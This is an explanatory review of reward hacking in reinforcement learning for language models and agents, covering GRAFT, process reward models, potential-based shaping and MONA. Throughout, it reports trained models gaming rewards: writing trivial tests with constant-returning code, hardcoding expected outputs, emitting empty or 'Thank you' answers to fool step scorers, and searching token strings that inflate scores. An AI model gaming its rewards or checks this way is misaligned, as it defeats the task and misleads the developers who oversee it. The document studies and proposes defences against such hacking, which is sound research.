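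GRAFT also needs a different baseline. Suppose four of eight responses are flagged hacks that earn 1, one is an honest success that earns 1, and three are failures that earn 0. The ordinary group mean is 0.625. With that baseline, the advantages of the four unflagged responses add up to −1.5 before scaling, so the neurons that the developers keep would receive mostly negative updates. GRAFT instead uses the mean of the unflagged responses, 0.25, so their advantages add up to zero.

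After the deletion, the model hacked in 1.6 per cent of trajectories, compared with 4.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. The paper's results table shows its solve rate in a version where hacking was impossible rising from 60.2 to 79.2 per cent, a gain of 19 points, although the text gives the gain as roughly 16. Routing only partly explains the low hacking rate. With no intervention, the model learned to hack in most trajectories. When Ward and colleagues trained both sets of neurons on every trajectory and then deleted one set, the model hacked in about 22 per cent. Routing accounts for the further fall to 1.6 per cent.

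GRAFT also kept the undetected hacks from spreading. Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38 per cent of trajectories, which already earned full reward. Removing the check therefore offered little extra advantage, and the model did not learn to do it. This does not explain the results in some smaller environments, where the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the second set of neurons may also have absorbed some of what the model learned from those hacks, but their evidence is weak.

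The method often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did, and it can't teach that task if every sampled trajectory is a hack. When only half the prompts allowed hacking, a simpler method did equally well, which was to encourage the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and remove that prompt afterwards. The researchers also chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, and all the reinforcement learning tasks had a single turn. Ward and colleagues applied routing to coding trajectories with many turns, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only in supervised training. In a single run, the trained model never hacked even when the prompt told it to, while the untrained model did so in roughly 30 per cent of tasks. They did not test routing in reinforcement learning on long trajectories, where one flagged action may sit among dozens of useful ones.

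### Synapses follow the broadcast signal

A synapse that follows a three-factor rule has no access to the reward itself, only to the signal that the brain broadcasts. If this signal is R + u, the mean weight change for a trace e that averages zero is

E[Δw] = η [ Cov(R, e) + Cov(u, e) ]

A local eligibility rule strengthens activity that raises the error in the reward signal just as it strengthens activity that raises the true reward. A plain Hebbian rule is more vulnerable because even a constant error biases it.

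The brain's learning signal can be wrong even when the external reward is correct. Experimenters can activate dopamine neurons directly with light. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes mice that learned to press a lever for this stimulation, and some kept pressing even when it came with a footshock.

Addictive drugs may have a similar effect, since many of them raise dopamine through their chemistry. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish modelled this by changing the TD error to

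δ = max( γ[R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D )

where D is the dopamine that the drug adds. (The original also adjusts the discount for the time spent in each state.)

The maximum matters more than the added D because it keeps δ from ever falling below D, so the predicted value rises with every dose. In one simulation, the drug had an ordinary reward of R = 1 and D was 0.025. With these values and a learning rate of 0.1, every 400 doses add another 1 to the predicted value. If the formula only added D, then without discounting or later rewards the prediction would settle at 1.025 and the TD error would disappear. The drug would then have the same effect as a slightly larger reward, as an ordinary error in a reward function does for a critic.

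With experience, simulated agents became more likely to choose the drug, although a large enough alternative reward could still compete. When the cost rose, they reduced their drug use less than their use of natural rewards. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the agents behaved in much the same way.

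### Tests of Redish's model

In blocking, an animal that already knows a light predicts food learns little about a tone that is later added to the light. TD learning explains this because the light already predicts the food, so there is no error left to learn from. In Redish's model a drug always produces a positive error, so if the reward is a drug instead of food, the animal should learn about the tone as well.

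In the first test of the model, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) found that blocking did occur with cocaine, contrary to what the model predicted (*Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*). Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested a related prediction in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicted that the remaining lever would keep gaining value, because even a small dose would produce a positive error, but the results did not fit.

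In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (2014), Jaffe, Pham and colleagues considered whether the model might apply only to some animals. Most of their rats showed blocking with both food and nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine showed blocking with food but not with nicotine, as the model predicts. In a 2021 review, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish uses this result to argue that drug use differs from addiction, and that the model may describe only the minority of animals that come to overvalue a drug. But the model can't explain why most animals would learn to compensate for the drug's dopamine, because it assumes they can't.

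The dopamine recordings fit the model better. The model predicts two dopamine surges in trained animals, one at the cue and one at the drug, and experimenters found both in rats trained with cocaine. Later work found the cue surge in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the drug surge in the shell, a separation that a single broadcast signal doesn't explain. According to *Disordered gambling*, tests in humans have been more mixed. The review also points out that the model seems to imply that only drugs can cause addiction, which makes gambling addiction hard to explain.

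Direct stimulation of dopamine neurons gives mixed evidence on whether dopamine acts as a TD error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that stimulation can undo blocking, which supports Redish's mechanism. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, however, rats learned which event followed which cue, but the cues that came before the stimulation did not gain value of their own. If natural dopamine works this way, a drug could strengthen an animal's expectation of the drug without raising the cue's value indefinitely.

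None of the studies discussed so far compares reward hacking under a three-factor rule and a backpropagated policy gradient on the same faulty reward. The closest is Qiu and colleagues' test, in which GRPO sometimes hacked a reward for short answers and the evolution strategy did not. When a three-factor rule and a backpropagated policy gradient are both unbiased, they follow the same expected gradient, including the part caused by the error in the reward. Any difference in hacking would then have to come from their noise, the size of their updates or the solutions they reach.

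## Do rewards for intermediate steps invite reward hacking?

An agent can collect rewards for intermediate steps without finishing the task, but one kind of intermediate reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Developers of language models usually reward each step with a learned score instead, and policies trained on those scores alone have repeatedly learned to hack them.

### Process reward models

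A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. An outcome reward model scores only the complete response. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 15, an outcome reward penalizes all 20 steps equally, while an accurate PRM gives the first 14 steps good scores and the 15th a bad one. In Motwani and colleagues' analysis, rewarding each correct step kept the required batch size from growing exponentially with the length of the task.

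PRMs differ in what their scores mean. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes correctness labels, which record whether a step is right, from value labels, which estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from that point. People can label correctness by hand, as they did for the PRM800K dataset. Sampling continuations, as in VinePPO, can produce value labels but takes a lot of compute. A PRM trained on value labels predicts the same quantity as a critic for the policy that generated the continuations.

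Liu and colleagues find that process reward models (PRMs) often beat outcome models at picking the best of several finished solutions. The advantage of PRMs is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the policy can adapt to their mistakes.

### A bonus the agent can collect again

The danger of step rewards was known long before language models. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

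In a smaller example from the same slides, an agent moves along a line, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that goes straight to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away, a round trip earns −2, as it did originally, and the exploit disappears.

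### Why a change in potential is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this correction. Let the potential Φ(s) be any function that gives each state a number, and add to each reward the discounted change in potential:

Fₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

The return from step t onwards becomes

G′ₜ = Σₖ γᵏ [ rₜ₊ₖ + γΦ(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ₊ₖ) ]

The step that enters a later state sₜ₊ₖ adds γᵏΦ(sₜ₊ₖ), and the step that leaves it subtracts the same amount. Every potential cancels except the first and the last. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, this leaves

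G′ₜ = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)

The agent's action at step t cannot change Φ(sₜ), because the agent is already in that state. Averaging over trajectories therefore gives, for every policy,

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action stays the best and the two rewards have the same optimal policies. This holds even if Φ is a poor guide to progress. Any hack that the original reward allowed also remains possible, as it does with RUDDER, which preserves the total reward.

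*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the condition on final states matters. If an episode could end in a promising but unfinished state with a high potential, the agent would keep the bonus without completing the task.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. A different bonus can be harmless in a particular task, but that is not guaranteed in general.

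The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a bad potential can still make learning arbitrarily slow by drawing exploration towards unproductive states, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). Sources differ on whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. Both can be right, because the cancellation works only if the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on entering it. Updating the potential only between episodes satisfies that condition.

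### A value function as the potential

If the potential Φ is the value function V, the shaped reward is the TD error, and Schulman and colleagues point out that the discounted sum of these rewards is the return minus a learned baseline. In a policy gradient that uses full returns, shaping the reward with a potential is therefore the same as subtracting that potential as a baseline, and it affects only the noise in the gradient estimate.

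For methods that learn action values, Wiewiora proved a similar equivalence in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial value estimates include the potential. The bonus therefore acts as an initial guess that experience can correct.

A value-type PRM could supply the potential. Each step would earn the change in the predicted chance of success, so an empty step would earn nothing, and the reward for an unjustified rise in the prediction would be cancelled by the end of the episode. As with a critic, the policy could exploit the PRM's errors only if λ were below 1, but at λ = 1 the scores would only reduce noise. *TACO* (2026) rewards tool calls in roughly this way, by comparing the outcome reward of a trial answer before and after the call. It uses the theorem to justify the design but does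 not claim a guarantee, partly because it applies GRPO's normalisation to the signal.

Developers more often use the scores themselves as rewards and add them up, so the total depends on the number of steps. If each step's reward is its estimated probability of being correct, ten trivial steps scored 0.9 each total 9, while a three-step solution with the same scores totals 2.7. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delayed endings. T1's reward for each further test may have had this effect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of the probability as a possible step reward. This is never above zero, so adding up the rewards favours fewer steps, and a response with no steps gets the highest possible total.

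### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped process rewards

The developers of the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the best-known decision against process reward models (PRMs). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why they abandoned an early attempt. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and it needed its own retraining pipeline.

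Instead of using process rewards, DeepSeek trained the model's reasoning with rules that checked the answer and its format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that learned preference rewards were used only in the last stage, once the reasoning skills were established. The rules were enough for a large improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples, solved 77.9 per cent of AIME 2024, compared with 39.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. This shows that process rewards were unnecessary in this case, but it does not show that every way of using them leads to hacking.

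### PURE: the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argued that the main cause of the hacking was the addition of step rewards. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Reinforcement learning adds the scores instead, so high scores elsewhere can make up for a wrong step. Their method, PURE, trains for the minimum. If w is the worst step of n, the return is

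Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

Steps after the worst one get no credit because they can't change the minimum. The returns also stay within the range of a single score, whereas a sum can grow with the number of steps.

To fit this into existing software, PURE multiplies each score by a softmax weight and then adds up the results as usual:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ exp(−rᵢ/κ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/κ)

As the temperature κ approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum becomes the minimum.

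Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real solution that has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The PRM gave negative scores to the wrong steps. The table shows each step's credit before any baseline is subtracted. The last column applies their formula at κ = 0.1, the value they used in training.

| Step | Score | Credit, sum | Credit, minimum form, κ = 1 | Credit, minimum form, κ = 0.1 |
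|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

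The sum form strongly reinforces the planning and discourages the calculation, so the model learns to plan without solving the problem. The minimum form makes every step less likely. At κ = 1, it penalizes the first wrong step most, which Cheng and colleagues present as an advantage. At κ = 0.1, it penalizes the first five steps equally, so PURE behaves much more like an outcome reward than the illustration suggests.

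### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One version of PURE used only process rewards, and another used only verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the final answer is correct. A third used process rewards for every problem and verifiable rewards for a tenth of them. The table shows each run's average accuracy (%) on five benchmarks at its best checkpoint.

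| Base model | Before training | Process rewards | Verifiable rewards | Process + 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had verifiable rewards. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30 per cent, below the untrained model's 39.5 per cent. With the minimum form, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. Runs with process rewards needed about 30 per cent as many steps as runs with verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. That comparison excludes the human labels and compute needed for the process reward model.

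Adding the verifiable rewards helped all three models, but the largest gain is fragile because it depends on one small benchmark. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 4-point improvement over process rewards alone came from AMC23, which has 40 problems. The model's score there rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent, while its average over the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The other two models' gains of 2 and 3 points were spread more widely across the benchmarks.

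Cheng and colleagues observed three hacks:

- **Planning without solving.** The model described a method but never carried it out, as the credits under summation would lead one to expect.
- **A single step.** The software treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped writing blank lines. This happened when the baseline subtracted the average step reward once for every step. With an average of 0.1, a response with a total reward of 0.5 keeps 0.3 if it has two steps but falls to −0.5 if it has ten. The policy chooses how many steps to write, so this baseline depends on its actions and biases the gradient. Dividing by the fixed maximum length removed the problem.
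- **No steps at all.** The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scored each step without knowing whether anything would follow, and found nothing wrong with these.

The third hack appeared in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. In the run with the minimum form, it began at step 270, when the process reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The minimum form delayed hacking about tenfold. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented hacking in the reported runs.

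Verifiable rewards were also vulnerable because the verifier checked only the answer. In a run with doubled process rewards, long and highly repetitive responses began to reach the right answer at step 361. The verifier marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from such responses hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

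### Is summation really the cause?

The experiments show that adding up raw step scores makes hacking much faster, but not that summation is the root cause, because using the minimum step score also rewards a model for avoiding the problem. In the nine-step example, stopping after the planning would have raised the sum only from 2.54 to 2.71, but the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. An extra step can never raise the minimum, so a model can best protect its score by making as few claims as possible.

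The minimum also depends only on the weakest step, so a solution with one doubtful step gets the same return as one in which every step is equally doubtful. If a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the correction gets no credit, although recovering from errors matters in long tasks. One wrongly low score also penalises all the good steps before it.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRM rewards without summing the step scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. One PRM, from Skywork, estimated the chance of success, and they used its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. The other PRM, from Qwen, identified the first error, and they used its lowest step score. Within 100 steps the reward reached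 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model always wrote one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

The second result closely resembles PURE's third hack. The first result is relevant to potentials, because the changes in a score add up to the last score minus the first. Rewarding changes therefore does not protect against hacking if the final score also comes from the PRM and no true outcome reward corrects it. Both runs used problems far too hard for the model, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Hacking would probably start later on easier problems.

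The two PRMs failed in different ways. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43 per cent of the gain in reward disappeared, so style accounted for much of the gain. They also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but no string raised the Qwen PRM's score above its starting level. Taking the minimum may make it harder to disguise a wrong solution, though the larger Skywork PRM, which doesn't take the minimum, also largely resisted the attack.

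### Other remedies

Later work supports the weakest-link idea more clearly for training PRMs than for training policies. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM from final answers alone by giving low-scoring steps more weight. This PRM outperformed others trained without step labels, but not those trained on human step labels. The paper still describes reinforcement learning with PRMs as an open problem because of reward hacking.

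*CAPO* (2025) has a language model read a complete response and mark the wrong steps, then penalises only those. Reading the whole response could reveal that nothing follows an empty opening, which PURE's PRM couldn't detect. But the judge is still a learned model whose errors the policy may exploit. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes methods that keep updating the PRM during training, without step labels, so that it can adapt to the policy's new behaviour. However, the PRM still needs regular retraining, which was one of DeepSeek's objections.

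Developers can also test a PRM before using it. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered 4,687 solutions without changing their correctness. Two PRMs were most sensitive to the position of steps, and two others to extra steps. A policy could exploit sensitivity to extra steps by padding its answers. The alterations were simple and fixed in advance, so a policy that adapts during training may find more weaknesses.

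Formal proofs allow a stricter check. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean in place of a learned judge, so plausible wording can't make an invalid step pass. But a valid step may not advance the proof, so a bonus for every valid step would again reward padding.

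## Does limiting how far credit travels prevent reward hacking?

Some reward hacks begin with an action that earns nothing by itself but makes a later payoff possible. An agent learns that action only if credit for the payoff travels back to it, so a method that passes no reward back can prevent these hacks. The same restriction stops the agent from learning useful long-term plans by trial and error, so an overseer has to supply the foresight. This approach has worked in small experiments, provided the overseer judged each action without seeing how it turned out.

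### Hacks that need a set-up

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward. For example, a chatbot may agree with a user's false belief because users rate agreement highly. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which would produce the high return without the others.

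Consider a coding agent that writes its own tests in the first turn and the code in the second. It earns r₁ for the tests and r₂ for the share of them that its code passes. Without discounting or a baseline, the ordinary policy-gradient estimate is

z₁(r₁ + r₂) + z₂r₂

If no reward travels back, the estimate is

z₁r₁ + z₂r₂

The only difference is the term z₁r₂, which gives the tests credit for the reward that the code later earns. Through this term an agent can learn to plan, and also to set up a hack. Suppose trivial tests score slightly worse than thorough ones, but the code then passes all of them:

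| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, no reward passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests by 0.29, while training without the extra term favours the thorough ones by 0.01.

Lowering λ in an actor-critic method doesn't have the same effect. Even at λ = 0, the credit for the tests includes the critic's prediction for the next state, and the critic soon learns to predict high rewards after trivial tests. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 does remove the later reward from the credit.

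Current agents attempt long hacks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take hours, found attempted exploits on 15 of 20 audited tasks. Several took 30 to 40 steps or more, though none earned a reward. The attempts used 5 to 45 per cent as many tokens as honest work on the same task. *SpecBench* (2026) scores the severity of reward hacking by coding agents in percentage points. Its worst case was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Neither benchmark shows how the agents acquired this behaviour. They may have learned it during training through credit from later rewards, or worked out the exploit during the task.

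### Approval in place of later rewards

An agent that learns only from immediate rewards would neglect any useful action whose benefit comes later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", deals with this by adding a second reward. In each state, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human ratings or a language model that follows written principles. To implement MONA, Farquhar and colleagues cut each trajectory into episodes of one step, add the approval to the reward and run an ordinary policy-gradient method.

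Approval replaces the critic's prediction in a one-step actor-critic, but it doesn't rise just because a state makes a hack easy. An overseer approves an action that sets up a hack only if it looks like a sensible way to do the task.

Process rewards alone don't prevent an agent from learning to set up a reward hack. Ordinary training adds each step's process reward to the rewards that follow, so a large enough later reward can outweigh a poor score for the set-up.

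Farquhar and colleagues express the difference as a theorem about incentives, using a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if a path of arrows runs from its action through X to something it is trained to maximise. In their notation, action aᵢ leads to state sᵢ. Ordinary training creates the path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

for every later reward rⱼ, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, action aᵢ is trained only on rᵢ^I and rᵢ^A, and no path to them passes through a later state. A MONA agent therefore has a control incentive over the immediate state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater believe that a bad action will turn out well.

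### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a task like the example above, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first turn, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem. Another copy of the model, which was not being trained, scored each test for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. In the second turn, the model wrote the code and received a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code.

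Both methods used the same rewards, with ten random seeds each. The only difference was that ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the tests. The researchers then checked the code against high-quality tests that were not used to compute the training reward.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, its test used an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that always returned a constant. Its training reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on the held-out tests. The MONA agent kept improving and wrote code that sorted the list. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, so a failure to find the hack does not explain the MONA agent's better result.

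Passing no reward back removes the pressure towards trivial tests, but it doesn't create pressure against them. If trivial and thorough tests earned equal scores, which kind the model wrote would depend on its initial habits. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that the scoring model probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. Filan objected that trivial tests are the easiest to write, so a model might drift towards them without any reward. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA therefore seems to need an overseer who rates the step that sets up a hack at least slightly below the alternatives, though the overseer doesn't have to recognise it as part of a hack.

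Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected what it explored.

### How far ahead can an agent safely look?

Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, shows what happens between the two extremes. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the second box is always worth the extra moves.

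The researchers computed approval from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, sometimes adding random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. They varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward counted towards each action. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50 is ordinary training.

With accurate approval, the agent did the task properly at a horizon of 1 and hacked more often as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but even when approval was very noisy, it performed well without hacking at some horizons. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task, yet it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

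The range of safe horizons also depended on the hack. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe when more boxes were needed. A developer would have to choose the horizon without knowing how many steps the shortest hack takes.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The short-sighted agent does better by luck, because the action with the best immediate reward also leads to the best final result. A MONA agent could set up a hack by the same kind of luck, so the theorem about incentives doesn't guarantee that it never hacks.

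The researchers also trained a neural network with PPO, starting from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't just make the agent less likely to discover the hack.

### When approval comes from outcomes

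An overseer's judgement takes time and money, so a developer might prefer to calculate approval automatically. One way is to have a frozen model finish the task after each action and use the final reward as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a two-step loan-review task. MONA had previously stopped the agent from using information it was supposed to ignore, but the agent began reward hacking again when approval was calculated this way.

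The agent still received none of its own later reward, so the theorem continued to hold. But the approval now contained a simulated version of that reward. If μ is the frozen policy, the immediate reward plus the average reward of the continuation is

Q^μ(s,a)

which is the action's value under the proxy reward, including the error. Any set-up that leads the frozen model to a higher proxy reward therefore earns approval. In the earlier example, an overseer who read the tests might give the thorough ones 0.9 and the trivial ones 0.3. A frozen model that finished the task might pass 70 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, which reverses the ranking.

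Step rewards estimated from rollouts can therefore carry the reward for a hack back to its first step, even if the agent optimises each step separately. This applies to value labels for process reward models and to the sampled continuations that some agent methods use to assign credit. *AttnSR* (2026) doesn't use continuations, but its step rewards also depend on the outcome. It uses the model's attention to select earlier steps that seem relevant to the final response, then rewards or penalises them depending on how the outcome compares with a running baseline. If a hack succeeds, the selected steps are rewarded, including those that set up the hack. This is not a problem where the final reward measures what the designer wants.

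Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | Hacks it could still reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Very few, but the agent can use only plans that the overseer could complete |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next | Those whose first step looks useful to the overseer |
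| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, does the same | Those that the predictor foresees and the overseer does not notice |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result is the approval | Those that the overseer might complete without realising it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any that work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | The same as in ordinary training |

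The main language-model experiments used the second source. Under the third, traders in a prediction market might correctly forecast a high reward without reporting that it would come from a hack.

Filan points out that giving an overseer more foresight is not always safer. The risk is greatest when the overseer can predict a good result but not the bad way the agent would reach it. An overseer who can't predict the result has no reason to approve the steps that set it up, and one who can also predict the agent's method will reject them. Filan's example is an agent that hands its goal to a company or program whose methods nobody can understand. Lindner thought such partial foresight was unlikely when a person imagines the future unaided, but agreed that it could arise with prediction markets.

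Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing exact approval with a learned version. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using Farquhar and colleagues' released data. With PPO, agents given ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent, while agents trained with MONA never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. These figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

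The learned approval came from two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so this result provides almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needed examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody has recognised.

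### Costs and objections

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected output, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. They argue that an agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in a single step than in a long sequence, but that depends on how much the agent can do in one step. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. An overseer might then evaluate the agent's approach after an hour of work, instead of scoring the result after a day.

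The agent also can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. In the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

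If approval equals the expected value of the next state under an expert's policy, the agent maximises the expert's Q(s,a) in every state. By the policy improvement theorem, its return is then at least as high as the expert's. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, but only to the extent that recognising a good action is easier than thinking of one. The guarantee applies to the proxy reward and assumes perfect optimisation.

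A deeper objection is that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted model. Pretraining teaches a language model to write text that stays coherent over many sentences, and MONA does not remove that ability. If the model already has a goal that a hack would serve, it could still plan the hack, and training would discourage the first step only if the overseer rated that step below the alternatives. Lindner accepts that a policy that plans hacks could score perfectly under MONA, but thinks training is much less likely to produce such a policy when no reward encourages it.

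Other parts of the training process can also bring back the incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their performance by changing their own future inputs. They found that adding meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system learns, can expose an incentive to do so. By the same reasoning, a developer who trained several MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward would be selecting for later rewards that the training itself ignored.

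Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring and correcting the reward would usually be enough. Their experiments also don't establish how much MONA would reduce performance in practice. They designed the tasks to provoke multi-step hacking, and left an auction task out of the main results because ordinary training never converged on the collusion they expected. Lindner said in June 2025 that the team had hoped for a very realistic demonstration but had not achieved one. Wang and colleagues now list MONA among the remedies for reward hacking by agents, but Heath's extension used the same small grid world. Deng and colleagues leave hacking through a sequence of intermediate actions to future work.
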